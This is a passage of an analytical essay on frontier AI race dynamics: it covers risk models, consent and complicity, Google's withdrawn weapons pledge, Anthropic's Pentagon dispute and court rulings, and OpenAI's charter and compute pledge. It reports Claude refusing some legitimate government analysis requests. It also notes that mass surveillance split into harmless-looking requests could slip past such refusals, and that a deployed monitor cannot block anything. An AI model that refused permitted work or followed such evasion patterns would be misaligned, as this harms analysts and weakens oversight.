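Frontier developers apply the colleague's argument to whole companies. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Anthropic relied on similar reasoning the following month, when it dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards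 were inadequate.

Unlike George, who would do some good just by working less eagerly than his replacement, a careful AI company does most of its good by getting ahead of careless ones, so it has to work fast. A company that sincerely believes the argument should also be glad to make way for a rival more careful than itself, as OpenAI's charter commits it to do in some circumstances.

### A worked example with invented numbers

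Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careless firm leads the field and 5% if a careful one does. With no careful firm in the race, a careless one is certain to lead. If a careful firm takes part, it has a 30% chance of leading, and the total risk becomes:

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 10% = 8.5%

Taking part therefore cuts the risk by 1.5 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that saves an expected 120 million lives, and someone who stayed out to avoid complicity would need a strong justification.

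The calculation assumes that the careful firm's entry changes only who leads, but its entry also brings money and talent into the field and gives rivals a reason to hurry. Entering reduces the overall risk only if speeding up the race adds less than 1.5 percentage points. If competition makes the careless firms cut enough corners to raise their risk from 10% to just over 12%, that is enough to cancel the benefit.

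The benefit also shrinks if the newcomer takes the lead from another careful firm. If half of its 30% chance of leading comes at the expense of a firm just as careful, the reduction falls to 0.75 points. The calculation is different for a firm already in the race. Its entry has already intensified competition, and leaving may not reverse that. Leaving could therefore give up the benefit without undoing the damage, so a company could be right to continue even if it was wrong to start.

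The chance of leading is the easiest of these inputs to estimate, since test scores, computing power and revenue show roughly who is ahead. But the developer with the best product this month may not be the first to build a system that could cause a catastrophe.

Nobody can measure the careful firm's 5% risk of catastrophe or the careless firm's 10%, because no AI catastrophe has happened and so there is no frequency to count. When AI Impacts asked researchers for their estimates, changing the wording of the question moved the median from 5% to 10%, a difference as large as the gap between the two firms. Outsiders with enough access could compare how often two companies' filters fail or how often their models escape from tests, but nobody knows how to work out from those counts how much the risk of catastrophe differs.

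The firm's effect on speed also cannot be measured, because that would require comparison with a world in which the firm never existed. An investigator could check whether rivals shortened their testing or released products earlier after the firm appeared. This might show that the effect was large, but showing that the effect was below 1.5 points would be hard.

### How a race can make everyone less careful

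*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this last effect. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses only its level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

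A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win, so its expected payoff rises by ε*se*/μ. But with probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and then it has only added ε to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*). The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

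This explains why more teams usually mean more danger. With many rivals, a team probably won't win, so it rarely suffers the consequences of its own recklessness, while the advantage from cutting corners is as large as before. The formula also explains why a high μ is safer. When skill matters much more than corner-cutting, teams gain little by taking risks.

Information about capabilities makes things worse. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks when it finds that it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close behind, because otherwise the runner-up could overtake it by taking more risks. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

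| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Both patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field. With μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%. When enmity and μ are both low, public information can be safer than private information. Reducing enmity always helps. In the table's 60% case, halving enmity lowers the risk to 20%.

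Armstrong and colleagues did not fit their model to real companies, so it can't supply the missing number in the worked example. But it does show that adding a team can raise the risk even if every team is rational and nobody wants a disaster. The teams in the model choose only once and can't respond to what a rival does, which matters a lot for the result about information.

### Would the others really carry on?

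Economists have since studied races in which firms can watch each other and react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop. Safety advances at a steady pace, and the danger grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, self-interest alone can lead them to slow down, and in between either outcome can sustain itself. Secrecy makes cooperation harder in this model because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and so gains more from breaking an informal truce. The 2013 result is therefore a poor argument against openness between companies that can still change course.

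*Racing to Ruin*, in which firms can stop but never restart, comes closer to what Hassabis and Amodei described. When the risk is low relative to the profits, each firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other does. The outcome then depends on how much each firm trusts the other to be rational enough to stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster is certain. At middling levels of trust, Fudenberg and Koh find that either stopping at once or racing to ruin can be self-sustaining. Detecting a rival's stop faster can backfire at first, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop.

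This weakens the central premise of the replaceability argument, that someone else will build the technology if the careful firm does not. If rivals are racing partly because they expect the firm to race, the firm is wrong to treat their behaviour as independent of its own. Its leaders would have to ask what rivals would do if the firm visibly stopped and made a credible offer to stay stopped.

One laboratory's caution may not reduce the risk enough. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories going from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that binds all three, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If only one laboratory slows to the common pace, its rivals also slow down,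 but by less, and the risk falls less than it would under the common rule. In the cases Gan calculated, adding laboratories raises the total risk, even where each one does slightly less research as a result.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they are not findings. The comparison is more useful than the absolute figures. It supports the developers' claim that restraint by one company is a weak substitute for a rule, and it weakens the position of any company that makes this claim while opposing a rule.

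### The people who never agreed

Even if the careful firm has calculated correctly, it exposes billions of people to a risk they didn't accept. Sun told Qureshi that ordinary people hear AI leaders describe the danger and then hear that those leaders are going ahead anyway. Most know nobody at an AI company and have no channel for objections, so some protest against data centres.

We let people impose risks on strangers without their consent, as drivers do on pedestrians. But most of us benefit from roads, the risk to each person is small, and elected governments set speed limits and require drivers to carry insurance. Frontier AI has few of these features so far. Its benefits may be widely shared, but a small number of firms set the level of risk, and Anthropic itself doubts that insurers could cover a catastrophe.

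The careful firm can answer that its entry lowers the risk for exactly these people from 10% to 8.5%, and that they would surely choose the lower risk. A doctor treats an unconscious patient on the same assumption. This is a good reply, but the firm has a financial stake in the option it assumes people would choose, and the doctor doesn't. Most people offered 10% or 8.5% would also want to know why nobody was negotiating for 1%. So if a firm relies on presumed consent, it also takes on a duty to push for the arrangement people would prefer to both, such as a binding limit on every developer.

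Even that limit would need to come from outside the industry. Gan's common rule maximises the laboratories' joint payoff and leaves out everyone else's losses, so the public might well want a slower pace than the firms would agree among themselves. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks publicly. It also warns that officials might come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Governments can consent on their citizens' behalf only if they know what they are consenting to, and a government that is itself racing is poorly placed to protect them.

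### Taking part in a wrong

A getaway driver is complicit in a robbery because he knowingly helped, even if the gang had another driver waiting. If building dangerous AI is wrong in the same way, the replaceability argument, that someone else would build it anyway, doesn't rebut the charge of complicity, because it concerns only whether a developer's participation changes the outcome.

How serious the charge of complicity is depends on what the person contributes, what they know and whether they share the aim. A cleaner at an AI company contributes almost nothing to the danger, while a researcher who makes training more efficient contributes directly. People who say publicly that AI could kill everyone can't claim they didn't know the risk. But they can truthfully say they don't want a catastrophe, whereas a getaway driver wants the money from the robbery. Their defenders would add that building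 AI, unlike robbing a bank, may do enormous good, so there may be no wrong to be complicit in. On that view, the main questions are whether the risk is justified and who gets to decide.

Some people would refuse George's job even if they were certain that refusing made the world slightly worse. Williams argued that this need not be squeamishness, because a person's deepest commitments are part of who they are. A theory that requires George to drop his commitments whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best outcome treats him as a means of carrying out their projects. This argument applies better to an individual than to a company, because a company has no conscience to preserve and its founders chose to create it.

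### Everyone thinks they are the careful one

Suppose three firms each believe that they would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe and that each of the other two would carry a 10% risk. All three accept the replaceability argument and enter. At least two must be wrong, either about themselves or about their rivals.

The people who judge whether a firm is careful are usually those who gain most from concluding that it is. They have shares, careers and a place in history at stake. They also see their own good intentions more clearly than their rivals'. Even a modest error in their judgement can undermine the case for entering the race. If the firm in the worked example would really carry a 9% risk, its entry cuts the total risk by only 0.3 percentage points, and a slight acceleration of the race would make its entry harmful.

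*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a race model in which a "Saviour's Trap" arises because players hold different beliefs about safety. Preliminary work on an extension suggests that the trap can also arise among rational players who invest different amounts in safety research. A firm might then get caught in the trap even if it is right, rather than self-deceived, in believing that it is more careful than its rivals.

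Bias does not refute the argument, because one firm may really be safer than the rest, but it does change what proof the firm owes everyone else. In *An analysis of Principle 1.2*, Becker (2018) criticised ACM for letting professionals cause intentional harm without requiring them to seek outside justification. That criticism applies more strongly here because the stakes are higher. A firm that says the world is safer if it develops AI alongside its competitors could state in advance what evidence would show otherwise, and let people who don't profit from the answer judge that evidence. It could also ask whether it would accept the same reasoning from the competitor it trusts least.

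### Doing harm and allowing it

Many people think it is worse to cause a harm than to fail to prevent one. A careful firm that stays out of AI development would at most have failed to prevent a catastrophe caused by a rival's AI, but a firm that takes part might cause one itself.

In the invented example, taking part gives the firm a 1.5% chance of causing the catastrophe itself (30% of 5%) and reduces the chance that a careless firm causes it from 10% to 7%. Someone who thinks causing harm and allowing it are equally bad will favour taking part, leaving aside any speeding up of the race. Someone who thinks causing harm is more than twice as bad as allowing it will favour staying out, because the 1.5 percentage points of risk the firm creates would outweigh the 3 it prevents. Someone who accepts an absolute ban on causing mass death won't make this trade at any ratio.

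Consequentialists reject the distinction between causing and allowing harm, since the victims die either way. A more moderate defender of the firm can accept the distinction but say that the ban on causing harm covers only intended or certain deaths, because a ban on every small chance of killing someone would forbid driving. But a 5% chance is not small, and the comparison with allowing harm assumes that founding an AI company is the only way to prevent it. Someone worried about careless developers could work on regulation, independent testing or public pressure without adding a competitor to the race.

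### Should people who worry about safety work there?

The same argument applies on a smaller scale to a safety researcher. If the researcher turns down the job, the company will hire someone else, so the difference between the two is what counts. If everyone who fears a catastrophe refuses, the company will fill its safety team with people who don't fear one.

The case for taking a safety research job at an AI company is stronger than the case for most other jobs there. Much of the work requires access to unreleased models and internal systems, which outsiders rarely get. Colleagues who build new capabilities may take the danger more seriously if they talk with someone who studies it. An insider can also notice and document reckless conduct. Under Principle 1.2 of the ACM code, professionals must report signs of risk, and if leaders do nothing, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle". If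 the company's leadership or incentives change, people with the right knowledge will already be in place.

Critics reply that a company can get most of the benefit of a safety team without following its advice. The team attracts idealistic recruits, reassures customers and gives lobbyists an argument against stricter rules. Some safety work also makes the product easier to sell, and the revenue pays for the next, more powerful model. Researchers who hold shares and like their colleagues can keep finding reasons to delay their objections.

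In Gan's model, if every laboratory raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety research from 5% to 25% while the race continued, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. That would be a large gain if the numbers were right, but the common rule on pace reduces the risk far more. A researcher might accept this and still point out that he can do safety research tomorrow, even though he has no power to impose a common rule.

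Culture affects the choice too. Sun said that people in Silicon Valley use "doomer" as a low-status label for anyone cautious. He said this steers impressionable young people away from careful work, though technical safety research has suffered less. A worried researcher who joins a company may make caution more respectable there, or may give the company credibility with other worried recruits.

Whether someone can justify working for an AI developer depends a good deal on the job. A researcher whose findings can delay a release has a much better case for joining than one who writes the safety chapter after the launch date is fixed. An engineer who speeds up training doesn't share the safety team's justification just because both work for the same employer. Before accepting, a candidate can ask when the team last stopped or delayed something, whether staff may publish unwelcome results, and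 what happens to their shares if they leave and criticise the company.

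## Military use: Google's withdrawn pledge and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2018 Google promised to keep its AI out of certain uses, including weapons, and in 2025 it withdrew the promise. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the use of its AI that the US government wanted removed, and the government tried to cut it off from public contracts. A promise about how customers will use a product is harder to keep than one about testing, because the customer decides how to use it, and an army often decides in secret.

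### Project Maven and Google's list

The US Department of Defense had far more drone video than its analysts could watch, and in 2017 it set up Project Maven to apply machine learning to the footage. Google supplied software that picked out objects such as vehicles. Gizmodo reported the contract in March 2018, and Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. About 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that "Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

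Pichai published Google's AI Principles on 7 June 2018, with a list of four kinds of application that the company would not pursue:

1. Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm.
2. Weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".
3. Surveillance technologies "violating internationally accepted norms".
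4. Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

He added that Google would continue to work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

A Google contract to build a guided missile would clearly have broken the second item. Maven is much harder to judge. Finding a vehicle in drone footage injures nobody, and an analyst might use the result to choose a target or to keep civilians out of danger. Whether the software "directly facilitates" injury depends on how the analyst uses the result, which Google couldn't see. The third item relied on norms that Google did not name.

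Still, the principles had some effect. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would comply with its principles. It also lacked some of the required government certifications. Other contractors, including the data company Palantir, continued the work on Maven, much as the replaceability argument would predict.

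### Why Google dropped the list

On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles that call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights but do not list any excluded applications. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change in a blog post. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead in developing it, and that companies and governments with democratic values should build AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

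Pichai had written in 2018 that Google would adapt its approach as it learned, so the company did not break its word by changing the list. But its stated reasons for the change only support working with democratic armies, which the old principles already allowed. They don't explain why Google needed to be free to build weapons or take part in surveillance that violates international norms.

Google had started returning to defence work before the revision. In December 2022 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion. In July 2025 Google received a contract worth up to $200 million for advanced AI, and that December its Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had also agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified work for any lawful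 government purpose. According to that report, under the contract the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google cannot enforce this because it has no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic entered defence work early and willingly. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March 2025. The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in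 which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

Anthropic had different reasons for the two limits. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may be able to buy the location records of millions of phones from a data broker. When people had to read such records, the volume protected almost everyone, but a model can read them all.

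Both limits are narrow. They don't cover surveillance of foreigners, and they allow Claude to help a person choose whom to attack.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept these two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom the Trump administration calls the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security and shut it out of military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat it as essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude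 without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, two days after Anthropic loosened its policy on pausing development. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### The government's response

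On 27 February, before the deadline passed, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and forbade any company that does business with the military from having any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

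The formal paperwork came afterwards. In a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it at least half of its revenue from defence-related clients and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. Anthropic submitted these figures itself in a lawsuit, and a court order blocked some of the measures within a month. Keeping the promise was expensive and risky, but according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion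 when it listed on the Nasdaq in November.

### What a usage policy can enforce

A usage policy lists what customers agree not to do. On its public service, Anthropic can help enforce the policy with software that monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. The court called the usage policy in this setting "a purely contractual limit".

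If an agency used Claude to sort the phone records of a million Americans, Anthropic could complain of a breach of contract only if someone told it about the use. Asking about military uses also carries risks. An Anthropic executive once asked a software supplier about Claude's part in a military operation, and Michael cited the question as evidence of the company's hostility, although Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The court order does not name the operation. Adevărul relays an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

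A model deployed on a classified network keeps the refusals its developer trained into it. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the Pentagon, reports that, according to the record in the Washington case, Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. These examples show how crude the method is. A model responds to the text it is given, which usually doesn't show what the answer is for. It may refuse to help an analyst who is trying to prevent an attack, but help with mass surveillance that is split into thousands of harmless-looking requests to summarise a document.

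Anthropic's refusal to sign was public, but only the Pentagon and its contractors could check whether they respected the limits while the old contract ran.

### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it.

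Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. After evidence showed that the company had no such access, the government argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

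The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, considered the second statute and sided with the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas's main argument was that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, in the ordinary sense of the word, by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the statute does not require a bad motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported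 that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treats "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

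The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since the two statutes define the risk differently. The courts' views of the Pentagon's motive are harder to reconcile. The appeals court thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing contract terms, whereas Lin thought a dispute over contract terms alone would not have led to such measures. Each account seems right about a different part of what happened. A worry about reliability could explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why a firm that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude for its payroll.

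The Washington ruling could also discourage safeguards that work. The majority described training a restriction into the model as manipulation, but a restriction that exists only in a contract does not change what the model does. A developer that trains its limits into the model, rather than trusting the customer to follow them, may therefore run a greater legal risk than one that relies on the contract alone.

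For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

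### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and a missile hit a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian authorities said more than 150 people died, most of them children. The six-month phase-out had just begun, so Claude was still running on military systems. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

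The allegation about the school arose from a Washington Post report in early March that Palantir's Maven Smart System used Claude to suggest and rank targets in Iran. Maven grew out of the project Google had left. Critics, including members of Congress, then asked whether AI had helped select the school. The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible and blamed outdated intelligence from when the building was part of the naval base next door.

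Based on the reports, Claude probably had a part in the wider targeting work, but they don't establish that it put the school on a list or that anyone relied on it to check the location. An old database entry could have misled an analyst without any AI being involved, or a model could have summarised the entry without mentioning its age. The system's logs might show which happened, but the Pentagon controls them, and Anthropic could not see the prompts.

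Amodei answered that such a use would not cross the company's limits, and as they are worded, he is right. The limit on weapons rules out systems that attack without human involvement, and in Iran, as far as anyone has shown, people approved the strikes. But the limit covers little. If a system proposes hundreds of targets and an officer has a minute for each, a human is involved in every strike but may catch few of the mistakes. Anthropic's own reason for the limit, that Claude could make a grave error, applies to much of that work too. A stricter rule might require a person to check the evidence for each target independently, though Anthropic would have had no way to see whether anyone obeyed it.

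### What other developers agreed

OpenAI had removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024. It announced a deal for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The contract allows all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it preserved three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. After criticism, the parties added a term barring intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Sam Altman admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

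OpenAI defends the arrangement on the grounds that it has technical protections Anthropic lacked, because it runs the models in its own cloud, keeps its safety filters in place and involves staff with security clearance. Amodei called these protections "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that The Information published. The published wording on weapons gives his view some support. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy.

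Elon Musk's xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems, Axios reported in February 2026. Meta's licence had banned military uses of its open-weight Llama models, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril. Because the models' weights are open, any remaining limits depend on the user's good faith. In 2025 Meta and Anduril began developing headsets for soldiers.

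### Who should set the limits

Hegseth's position rests on democratic accountability. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but the public has no say in who runs Anthropic. If Amodei may decide how an army uses software, so may an executive with worse judgement, who might forbid its use to defend an ally he dislikes. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to Trump, adds that a commander faces uncertainty if the maker of a vital tool reserves control over lawful uses. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders once said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. If so, the objection is serious, because soldiers under attack can't wait for a company's approval. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

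The democratic argument is strongest against a supplier that can interfere during an operation, or that has no competitors. Anthropic had no access to the deployed models, and Hegseth said he had plenty of other vendors. A government that can buy elsewhere keeps its power to decide. Drug companies have refused to supply American prisons with drugs for executions, and their refusal did not give them the role of the courts. But the government's ability to buy elsewhere also weakens the case for refusing, since the Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI by the end of the day. Anthropic's refusal did not keep frontier AI out of the military, though it probably made OpenAI's terms more cautious.

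Developers have a better claim to set limits where they know something the customer doesn't. The limit on autonomous weapons is like a crane manufacturer's warning about maximum load. Being elected doesn't give a president knowledge of how often Claude mistakes an ambulance for an army truck. Such a limit should lapse once tests show that the model is reliable enough, and the Pentagon could run those tests itself.

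Surveillance is different, because the limit rests on a judgement about how much power a state should have over its citizens. Anthropic has no special knowledge of that, and its complaint that the law is out of date is a matter for Congress. But until Congress acts, "all lawful uses" leaves a great deal to the discretion of the department that wants to use the technology. The law also sets few limits on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive on them calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban them.

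The Pentagon says it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). If so, accepting the two limits would have had little effect on it beyond setting a precedent. Hegseth may reasonably have feared that precedent, since every other supplier could have asked for its own conditions, but he could have avoided it by buying from someone else.

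Punishing the refusal is much harder to defend than disagreeing with it. Someone can believe that elected governments should have the last word on war and still want suppliers to be able to refuse. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Susan Rice, told the appeals court in October that no company can keep a commitment to safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 2026).

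Congress could write both limits into law, which would bind every supplier, including those that agreed to allow all lawful uses. It could also give an independent inspector the right to read the classified logs that Anthropic could never see.

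## OpenAI's charter and the computing power it promised to safety research

OpenAI made two promises about its own conduct, whereas Google's and Anthropic's limits on military use applied to their customers. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing if a careful rival came close to building artificial general intelligence, and in 2023 it pledged a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. It worded both promises so loosely that it is hard to say what they required.

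### The 2018 charter

OpenAI was a non-profit research laboratory when it published its charter in April 2018. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It would count the mission as fulfilled even if someone else built AGI with its help.

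The charter gives OpenAI four groups of duties. Its main duty is to humanity, and it must avoid uses of AI that harm people or unduly concentrate power. It must do the research needed to make AGI safe and encourage others to adopt the results. It must stay at the cutting edge, because it thinks advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. It must also cooperate with other institutions, although it already expected to publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grew.

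The charter's best-known clause, one of its safety duties, commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. The details would vary by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

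The clause is a sensible answer to the racing problem. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader would have no reason to cut precautions if the runner-up had credibly promised to help. OpenAI cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one way it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. Another was a cap on investors' returns, which it dropped in 2025.

OpenAI did not say who would decide whether the commitment applies, so its own leaders would. They would have to find that a competitor is careful, shares their values and is ahead. Suppose they gave the competitor a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and OpenAI a 70% chance. The competitor would meet the suggested threshold, but OpenAI would still expect to get there first and could say the commitment did not apply. If the estimates were reversed, OpenAI would have to stop competing. Outsiders could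 not check either estimate, and the leaders making them also have to persuade investors that OpenAI is winning.

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for such help, since its best public model was slightly ahead of OpenAI's in November 2026. But a better product doesn't prove that a company is close to AGI, and OpenAI could dispute the other conditions. OpenAI could also reasonably hesitate because combining the two leading laboratories would concentrate power, which it promised in its charter to avoid.

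OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, testified that Anthropic was initially excited about the idea, according to Drew in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Because the talks followed a leadership crisis, they are little evidence of how OpenAI would apply the clause.

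### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. It gave the team four years to work out how to control superintelligence. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI admitted that it had no method for this and that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. It planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then scale up that researcher's work with vast amounts of computing power ("compute"). OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

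Accounts of the promise differed from the start. In its own summary of the announcement, OpenAI left out "over the next four years". The South China Morning Post left out "to date", so its readers could think the promise covered chips OpenAI had yet to buy. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* described the promise as a fifth of the company's current computing power, while the Center for AI Safety wrote only of "20% of OpenAI's compute".

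The team didn't know either. One person familiar with its work told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that OpenAI never explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

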